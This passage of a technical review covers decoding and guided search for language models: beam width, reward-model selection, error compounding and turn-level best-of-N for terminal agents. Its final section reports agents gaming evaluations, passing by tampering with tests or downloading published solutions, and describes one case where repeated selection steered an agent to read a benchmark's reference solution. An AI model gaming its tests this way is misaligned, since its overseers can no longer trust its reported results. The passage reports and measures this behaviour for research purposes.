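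When a text has an improbable token followed by probable ones, a narrow beam usually discards it at the improbable token, before the later ones can make up for it. Cohen and Beck tested this explanation by preventing beam search from choosing tokens much less probable than the best available one. Output quality then stopped declining as the beam widened, which is strong evidence that these choices caused the decline.

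Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, express the advantage of a narrow beam as a penalty. They use *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. For each token, the penalty is the squared difference between its surprisal and that of the most probable token at the same point:

penalized score = log-probability − λ × sum of the squared differences.

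In the helicopter example, the words of "a helicopter" each have a surprisal of 0.51, while those of "an autogyro" have 0.92 and 0. Only "an" has a higher surprisal than the most probable word in its position. The difference is 0.41, which gives "an autogyro" a penalty of 0.16λ. "A helicopter" has the higher penalized score once λ exceeds about 0.64. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the text with the best penalized score is the one that greedy decoding finds. A similar penalty on sets of k texts gives beam search of width k.

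"If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?" argues that narrow beams work well because they spread surprisal (how unexpected each word is) evenly over a text, which some psycholinguists think people prefer. On 1,000 sentences translated from English to French, BLEU fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500. With penalties meant to encourage even surprisal, BLEU stayed at about 36 at width 500.

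A simpler explanation for those results is that most of the benefit may come from avoiding very improbable tokens, as in Cohen and Beck's test. The penalties that measured evenness most directly, such as the variance of surprisal, helped the least. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because those penalties do not also discourage high surprisal.

### Models trained on human preferences

The translation models had learned to imitate human translations. Many later language models also learn from human preferences, for example through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the token probabilities of such a model encode a learned reward. Searching for the model's most probable text amounts to searching for the text with the highest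 learned reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. A wider beam therefore selects more strictly on a learned score, much as a larger N does in best-of-N.

In one test of this, a model with 2.8 billion parameters summarized 256 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with ones that people had preferred. Going from one beam to five raised the model's win rate by 10% to 15%, but with more beams the win rate fell and the summaries became far longer. With 20 beams, one summary of a post about a workplace injury went on to repeat the post almost word for word.

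A second model, with 6 billion parameters, was trained on preferences with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Two beams raised its win rate and shortened its summaries, but with five or seven beams, the win rate declined and the summaries became much longer. The two models differed in more than their training method, so the comparison doesn't show that PPO makes a model more vulnerable than DPO does.

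Rafailov and colleagues interpret the growing length as a sign of overoptimization. They note that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so quality may have declined more than measured. The translation models instead produced texts that were too short, but in both cases wider search favoured lengths that the scorer wrongly rewarded.

### A formula for the largest useful pool

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general limit on beam width. The paper considers searches in which each step adds a paragraph of reasoning instead of one token. A beam of width k keeps k texts and draws k continuations of each, so there are n = k² candidates at every step.

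Their model of a single step makes two assumptions. First, each score equals true quality plus independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Second, exactly one of the n candidates is correct, and its quality exceeds that of all the others by Δ. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores benefits from selection, while the one correct score does not. For large n, the best wrong candidate's score exceeds its quality by about

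σ√(2 log(n−1)).

If this overestimate exceeds Δ, a wrong candidate's score will typically be the highest. Setting the two equal gives the largest pool that Dalal and colleagues expect to be useful:

largest useful pool = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

When Δ/σ is 1, the largest useful pool is 2.6 candidates, so no width above 1 should help. The limit rises to 16 candidates, or width 4, when Δ/σ is 2.33, and to 91 candidates, or width 9, when it is 3. If the formula holds, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

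The team tested widths 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generated the answers. The two scorers were a process reward model, which estimated whether the latest step was correct, and the language model's own *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Lower perplexity gave a higher score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

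| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward, width 1 | Process reward, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With the process reward model as the scorer, all three language models did best at width 4, with gains of up to 8.9 percentage points. With perplexity as the scorer, wider search had almost no effect on Qwen and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. If the results at different widths are independent, these declines are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, so chance could explain them. The benefit of the process reward model is much clearer because it appears in all three language models.

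### Whether a larger pool must lower accuracy

These results are consistent with the formula but hardly test it. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, which they say are not directly observable. They inferred from the lack of improvement that Δ/σ was low for perplexity, and from the improvement up to width 4 that it was at least about 2.33 for the process reward model. Almost any pattern of results would have matched some value of Δ/σ. They also tested no width above 4, because a single run at width 4 on one subject took about a week on one processor. The experiment therefore could not show whether the process reward model has a turning point.

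The predicted decline also doesn't follow from normal error alone. Suppose each candidate has the same chance p of being correct, however large the pool is, and all scores have equally variable normal errors. The log-odds that a candidate with score s is correct are then

log(p/(1−p)) + (Δ/σ²) × (s − the midpoint between the two qualities).

This rises steadily with s, so a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. A larger pool then can't lower accuracy, for the reason given in the section on one selector. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves the same result for scores on a discrete scale.

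The table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate is correct under each of the two assumptions about correct candidates, with Δ/σ = 1.

| Candidates | Exactly one is correct | Each has a 25% chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 9 | 36% | 56% |
| 16 | 26% | 64% |

For this value of Δ/σ, the formula gives a limit of 2.6 candidates. Yet with a fixed share of correct candidates, accuracy more than doubles as the pool grows to 16. Accuracy falls in the middle column because every candidate added to the pool is assumed to be wrong. Even then, selection does much better than picking at random from the 16, which would be right 6% of the time.

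In an actual beam search, a larger pool should usually contain more correct candidates, because the model draws more continuations. Dalal and colleagues defend their assumption as the hardest case, and note that it makes their limit a lower bound on the safe width. They also predict that quality declines beyond this limit, but a lower bound can't show where the decline starts.

Their theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement when the pool is smaller than its supposed maximum useful size, because the upper bound on the chance of choosing a wrong candidate approaches 100% as the pool approaches that size. The square-root approximation is also too large for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.33σ, while the exact average is 1.74σ.

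Unequal error across candidates is a more plausible cause of a decline. As the section on one selector showed, quality can fall as N grows when errors vary most among the worst candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same effect when answers are either right or wrong. Normally distributed scores can produce reward hacking if the scores of wrong answers vary enough.

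In *UniScale* (2026), a verifier's scores for correct answers clustered near 1, the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The paper describes the scores for wrong answers as randomly scattered. The highest scores may still have gone mostly to correct answers, so the scatter among wrong answers doesn't by itself show that a larger pool would have lowered accuracy.

The translation studies suggest another explanation for the perplexity results. Scoring by perplexity is the same as scoring by average log-probability per token, so it resembles a length-normalized beam search. If the declines for Llama and Mistral are real, they may occur because the most predictable reasoning is not the most accurate. That would be a model error, which independent noise could not produce.

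Dalal and colleagues looked at individual biology questions to see how the search failed. In 25 cases where Mistral was right at width 1 and wrong at width 4, the wrong answer consistently had the better perplexity score. This is weak evidence that the scorer favoured wrong answers, because a wider search tends to find better-scoring answers whether or not they are right. In one case, a correct partial answer lost to a wrong one by 0.009 points. The two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections. The team treats this as a warning sign, but the top scores also get closer together as the pool grows, and a narrow margin does no harm when both candidates are correct.

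They also suggest subtracting the estimated overestimate from the winner's score, but have not tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but the correction could matter when the system compares the winner with an answer it did not select from a pool.

Studies with larger pools also suggest that the scorer matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept the beam width at 4 but drew up to 12 continuations of each text, for pools of up to 48. With the largest pools, its process reward model outperformed a scorer trained only on final outcomes by 4.9% on two sets of mathematics problems. A third scorer, trained on automatically generated labels, did substantially worse, and its results varied more with pool size.

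Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before trying a wider beam. If width 2 doesn't help, they advise against going further. But an improvement at width 2 doesn't show that larger widths are safe. The PPO-trained summarizer improved with two beams and then got worse with five, so a developer has to test the width the system will use.

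## How selection errors multiply over the steps of a guided search

In guided search, a beam search uses scores from a process reward model to choose which partial solutions to keep. This avoids the computation of finishing solutions that have already gone wrong, but an ordinary beam search never goes back to a partial solution it has discarded. If it discards every one that could still have led to the right answer, it uses the rest of its budget on solutions that will fail, however accurate the later scores are. A search with 24 steps chooses what to keep 24 times, whereas best-of-N on complete answers chooses only once.

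Suppose a search has 24 steps, and each step carries a 2% risk of losing the last good partial solution. The search gets through all 24 steps with probability 0.98^24, or 62%, so it fails 38% of the time. Keeping the total risk to 5% would require a risk of about 0.2% per step.

### The risk at one step

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive a minimum for the risk at one step. They call a partial solution *viable* if it can still reach the right answer. In their model, a score is the true value plus a fixed bias plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose a pool contains V viable partial solutions and W non-viable ones, and the search keeps only the top scorer. Let Γ be the largest lead, before noise, that any viable one has over any non-viable one. Then for any number λ,

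risk of keeping a non-viable one ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^W],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

The proof sets a cutoff λ points above the best viable score before noise is added. The probability that every viable score stays below the cutoff is at least Φ(λ/σ)^V. The expression in square brackets is the minimum probability that noise lifts some non-viable score above the cutoff. If both happen, the search keeps a non-viable partial solution. The bound holds for every λ and is most informative at the λ that makes it largest.

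The table gives exact risks for a simple case, calculated from the same model. The pool has 16 partial solutions, and before noise is added, each viable one scores 2σ higher than each non-viable one. The search fails if it keeps no viable partial solution.

| Viable partial solutions among the 16 | Risk if the search keeps 1 | Risk if the search keeps 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 41% | 11% |

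With four viable partial solutions and one survivor, the bound proves that the risk is at least 1.8%. The true risk is about three times as high.

The risk depends heavily on how many partial solutions are viable. A weak language model writes fewer viable continuations that could score highly, and more non-viable ones that might score too highly by chance. A good selector is therefore least able to compensate for a weak language model when its help would matter most.

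A larger pool is more likely to contain a viable continuation. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being viable, a pool of 16 has no viable continuation 19% of the time, and a pool of 64 has none only 0.1% of the time. Joo and Klabjan warn that a larger pool also gives noise more chances to lift a non-viable partial solution to the top. As the previous section showed, this can't lower accuracy if the share of good candidates stays the same and all scores have normally distributed errors with the same variance.

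### Multiplying the risks

For a whole search that keeps one partial solution at a time, Joo and Klabjan prove that

chance of staying viable to the end ≤ average of (1 − δ1)(1 − δ2)…(1 − δT).

Here T is the number of steps and δt is the minimum risk at step t, given everything before it. δt includes the risk that the language model writes no viable continuation. The steps don't have to be independent, because each δt is conditional on the earlier steps.

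If every pool had four viable partial solutions out of 16, as in the top row of the table, a search that keeps one at each step would fail 77% of the time over 24 steps, while one that keeps four would fail about 1% of the time. In a real search, the number of viable partial solutions would change from step to step, because keeping fewer of them usually leads to fewer viable continuations.

Keeping several partial solutions helps because the search then loses every viable one only if several non-viable ones outscore them all at the same step. This is unlikely when the scoring errors are independent. But suppose the pool has one viable partial solution and 15 non-viable ones that all reword the same mistake, so noise raises or lowers their scores together. Either all 15 outscore the viable one or none do, so the risk of losing it is 8% whether the search keeps one partial solution or four.

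The proof assumes that the selector's errors shrink or stay the same from step to step, because scores should become more reliable as the search nears the final answer. The total risk can therefore grow with depth even if no later step is riskier than the first.

### Keeping partial solutions that differ

To deal with errors that similar partial solutions share, Joo and Klabjan propose *maximin search*. At each step, it keeps the set of m partial solutions with the highest value of

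sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities).

The similarity of two partial solutions is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the process reward model's internal representation of them. The sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each partial solution paired with itself. B reflects how large the selector's errors might be. If similar partial solutions have similar errors, in a precise mathematical sense, the subtracted term is the largest total error the set could have, so the rule picks the set with the highest guaranteed total quality.

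Suppose a search must keep two of three partial solutions. Two are nearly identical and score 0.90 and 0.88, while the third is unrelated to them and scores 0.80. With B = 0.3, the near-identical pair gets 1.78 − 0.3 × √4, or 1.18. The pair scoring 0.90 and 0.80 gets 1.70 − 0.3 × √2, or 1.28, so the search keeps that pair.

The team tested the rule with two small language models, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, and four sets of math problems. Each search produced up to 16 or 64 solutions. At each step, it kept a quarter of the partial solutions and generated four continuations of each one it kept. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems answered correctly.

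| Language model and number of solutions | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improved on ordinary guided search by 17% to 35% on average. These relative gains depend heavily on two sets of 30 very hard contest problems. In one case, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 88%, when the number of problems solved rose from fewer than three to five. The published scores imply smaller average relative gains of 3% to 28%, depending on the language model and the number of solutions. Over all 16 combinations of language model, problem set and number of solutions, accuracy rose by an average of about 2 percentage points.

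The comparison with best-of-N is more convincing. Ordinary guided search did worse than best-of-N in nine of the 16 combinations, while maximin search never did worse and did better in 11. Maximin search used the same process reward model without retraining and, with 16 solutions, added only 0.27% to the running time. The scores therefore contained useful information that ordinary guided search lost by keeping only the top-scoring candidates.

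Random noise also reduced accuracy less in maximin search than in ordinary guided search, although the penalty targets shared errors. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added to the scores on 100 problems, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%.

### A small bias repeated at every step

Some guided systems choose each next step at random, with a probability proportional to the language model's probability times the selector's score, instead of keeping the top scorers. If the scores are exact, this produces outputs in the right proportions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in the scores can build up.

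In their example, a model writes a string of H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c. The goal is a random string without c. The correct score for a partial string without c is the probability that the remaining letters also avoid c, and a string containing c scores zero. The selector's score, however, is too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest letter is a.

The system then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half, an excess of about ε/4. After H letters, the expected number of a's is too high by about εH/4. In correct strings, that number has a standard deviation of √H/2, so the bias is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. The output distribution's distance from the correct one therefore grows in proportion to ε√H, until it nears its maximum.

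When ε is 10%, the probability of any event is off by at most 2 percentage points after one letter. It can be off by about 19 points after 100 letters and about 98 after 10,000. By then, nearly every string generated has more a's than almost any string drawn from the correct distribution.

Yet every string still avoids c, so all of them would pass a test that only checks for c. The error distorts the proportions of the outputs, unlike the failure in which a search loses its last viable partial solution. This distortion matters if the system should produce varied outputs or stay close to the original model.

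Errors don't always build up. Rohatgi and colleagues call scores *consistent* if the score of each partial text equals the average score of its continuations, weighted by the model's probabilities. Consistent scores are the exact scores for some other goal, so choosing steps in proportion to them achieves that goal exactly. The scores of the intermediate texts cancel when we multiply the probabilities of all the steps, so the final result is only as wrong as the scores of complete texts.

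When a selector learns to score each partial text separately, its scores need not be consistent with each other, whereas scores calculated as the ratio of two language models' probabilities for the same text are automatically consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues think this may explain why these implicit scores seem to guide generation better than explicitly learned scores, though the implicit scores may be harder to learn.

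### How exact scores can mislead a beam search

A beam search can fail even when its scores are consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which it fails although the scores have no errors. In the 20-step version, a model writes 20 binary digits at random. A string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

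The score of a partial string is the average reward of its random continuations. For the first ten digits, the score is 1/512 for strings that start with 1 and 1/1,024 for strings that start with 0. A beam search with a width of up to 512 therefore discards every string that starts with 0 by the tenth digit, and ends with a reward of 1/512. Choosing digits at random in proportion to probability times score gets the full reward, which is 1, a third of the time.

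The scores mislead the search because they are based on random continuations, while the search uses the scores to choose how to continue. If it had kept a string starting with 0, it could have used the scores in the second half to choose the right digits. If each score were instead the best reward still possible, even a beam of width 1 would find a reward of 1.

Developers often train process reward models on the results of random continuations, so these models estimate the average result. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that random sampling is better than beam search at finding high rewards in some cases and worse in others.

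### Letting the search go back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that can undo its own choices so that errors don't build up. From any partial text, it can add a step or remove the latest one, and it picks among these moves at random in proportion to their weights. The weight of each possible addition is the language model's probability for it times the score of the resulting text. The weight of removing the latest step is the score of the current text.

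If the current text scores 0.6 and its continuations also average 0.6, VGB is as likely to go back as to go on. If the continuations average only 0.2, it goes back 75% of the time. VGB is therefore likely to back out of a partial text that scored too high once its continuations turn out to be poor. Going back also helps when scores lag by a step and reflect only whether the previous choice was good.

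The errors cancel because an inflated score increases the tendency to move to a text from the shorter one before it and the tendency to go back by the same factor. If VGB runs long enough, it produces each complete text with probability proportional to the language model's probability for that text times its final score. This holds regardless of the errors in the partial scores, as long as the final scores are exact.

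The errors do affect how long this takes. If every partial score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct one, the number of moves needed grows roughly as H² × (1 + ε)^4 for texts of H steps. After that many moves, VGB may have only about a 1 in 8(1 + ε)H chance of having reached a complete text. Repeating the run until it reaches one raises the total to about H³, though a known refinement brings this back to H². For a text of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million moves, compared with a thousand for ordinary generation.

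The guarantee is weaker if the errors are bounded only on average and the final scores may also be wrong. The number of moves then grows as H^5, and VGB gives most texts at least about 1/H of the probability they should have. Drawing a number of outputs proportional to H and choosing the best can still achieve nearly the intended average reward, but this requires a reliable way to check the outputs.

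The tests of VGB used small models and short texts:

- With learned scores on the three-letter task, VGB's outputs were closer to the correct distribution than those of ordinary step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.
- A model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but the mix of data types and the share of distinct test cases hardly changed.
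- In sentences of 32 tokens that had to avoid the letter "e", VGB's output was more coherent according to GPT-4o-mini.
- On a task of completing sequences of brackets, no tested setting of two simpler methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

Most of these improvements required extra computation. Each run also stopped as soon as it produced a complete text, which saves time but can bias the results, so the tests don't strictly confirm the theory. None of the tests involved long mathematical reasoning, where losing the last viable partial solution matters most.

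### Guided search against independent attempts

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that beam search with a process reward model beat best-of-N on mathematics problems when the compute budget was small, but its lead disappeared as the budget grew. More search could lower accuracy on easy problems, though it helped on moderately hard ones.

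In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared guided search with independent attempts by the same language model. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models with two kinds of selector. One kind estimated the chance that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and the other, a process reward model, judged whether each step was correct. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

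The table shows the coverage of guided search minus the coverage of independent attempts, in percentage points, for one of the language models. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the team left problems of that difficulty out of the training data.

| Problems | Chance estimates, 1 solution | Chance estimates, 32 solutions | Process reward, 1 solution | Process reward, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
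| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search was better in every row when each method produced one solution, but worse in every row when each produced 32. It fell behind despite generating about eight times as much text, with eight continuations for each partial solution it kept. Yu and colleagues suspect that the process reward model was weaker than the other selector because of errors in its training data.

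To find the cause, they examined searches that kept eight of 64 partial solutions at each step. They counted a partial solution as viable if at least one of four random completions reached the right answer, or one of 16 for harder problems. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the selector discarded every viable partial solution at some step. In the rest, the language model had failed to write a viable one.

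These percentages probably exaggerate the harm from bad selection. A partial solution counts as viable even if only one completion in 16 succeeds, perhaps by luck, and discarding it loses little. Coverage also favours independent attempts, because they differ more than solutions that share their early steps. A system that must return one answer can benefit from that variety only if it can recognize the right solution. In Joo and Klabjan's experiments, which required a single answer, ordinary guided search and best-of-N were much closer in performance.

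Yu and colleagues found a more direct sign that the selectors were discarding too much. Instead of keeping the top eight partial solutions, they chose at random, with higher scores more likely to be picked. On the unfamiliar problems, this raised the share of steps at which the search kept a viable partial solution by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the settings. Under one of the best settings, the highest-scoring partial solution was at most 11% more likely to survive than the lowest-scoring one, if scores lie between 0 and 1. An almost random choice therefore kept viable partial solutions more often than picking the top scores did, probably in part because it kept more varied ones. The team didn't measure whether this led to more solved problems.

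Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) also found, in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, that guided search can do worse than best-of-N. Joo and Klabjan report that Cinquin et al. traced this to inaccurate scores for partial solutions, and that the gap widened with deeper searches and on unfamiliar problems. The product of risks predicts this effect of depth, but the effect would also appear if the scores became less accurate at later steps.

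### Selecting every action of an agent

The strongest contrary evidence comes from AI agents that work in a computer terminal. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose four or eight actions at every turn. A second language model compared the proposals and chose one for the agent to carry out. This repeats best-of-N dozens of times and keeps only one candidate each time, which is the arrangement where the theory predicts the most trouble.

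The experiment ran 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long terminal tasks, four times each in every setting. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed and the percentage in which the agent submitted wrong work, averaged over two selectors.

| Agent's model and result | No selection | 4 proposals | 8 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, passed | 73.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| K2-Horizon, wrong submission | 20.2 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
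| Qwen3.6, passed | 47.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6, wrong submission | 44.9 | 38.5 | 34.6 |

Selection raised the pass rate for both models. It also cut the average number of turns from between 65 and 70 to about 41 with four proposals and 35 with eight, which leaves fewer chances for error. However, it required generating 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens.

Bhandari and colleagues then checked for reward hacking, where an agent passes by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests or downloading the published solution. A language model with access to the task files and the full record of each attempt classified 17 of the 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking: 4 of 430 without selection, 9 of 931 with four proposals, and 4 of 939 with eight. Reward hacking did not visibly increase with more selection, although 17 cases are too few to rule out a modest increase.

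Selecting among eight distinct proposals applies up to 1.2 nats of selection pressure per turn by the earlier measure, or about 41 nats over 34 turns. A single best-of-N selection could never reach that in practice. Yet this much selection didn't produce the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured with single selections, and there are several possible reasons.

Part of the answer may be that the reward hacking measure counts only agents that cheated and passed. It leaves out honest but wrong work that the selector overrated, which is closer to what earlier sections called selector error. For K2-Horizon, the share of wrong submissions hardly changed with selection. Its pass rate rose mainly because fewer attempts ran out of room for text or ended in a technical error. The model that judged the cheating was also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so it may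 have missed some of the same cheating that selector missed.

Repeated selection can reinforce a shortcut. In one case, at turn 21 of a task with unclear instructions, the selector chose an attempt to access the benchmark's online repository, on the grounds that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

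The selectors were also much stronger than those in the mathematics experiments. Kimi-K3, one of the two, passes about 88% of these tasks when it works alone, more than either model the agents used. It read the whole history and compared the proposals. Yu and colleagues built their selectors from the same 7-billion-parameter models that wrote the solutions. Bhandari and colleagues didn't try a selector weaker than the agent's model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement depends on the selector's strength.

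Mistakes in a terminal are often recoverable, too. In one attempt, the agent put two lines of a web server's configuration in the wrong order. At the next turn, the selector chose a proposal that also tested the configuration. The test failed, and the agent fixed the order one turn later. The error message let the agent repair the current state, even though the search never went back to an earlier one.

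Recovery makes a search much less likely to end off course. Suppose again that each of 24 steps has a 2% risk of taking a correct solution off course, but that a solution off course has a 10% chance of recovering at each later step. The search then ends off course 16% of the time instead of 38%. Written reasoning can also recover if the language model detects its own mistakes, so the product of risks describes the worst case, in which the reasoning never recovers.
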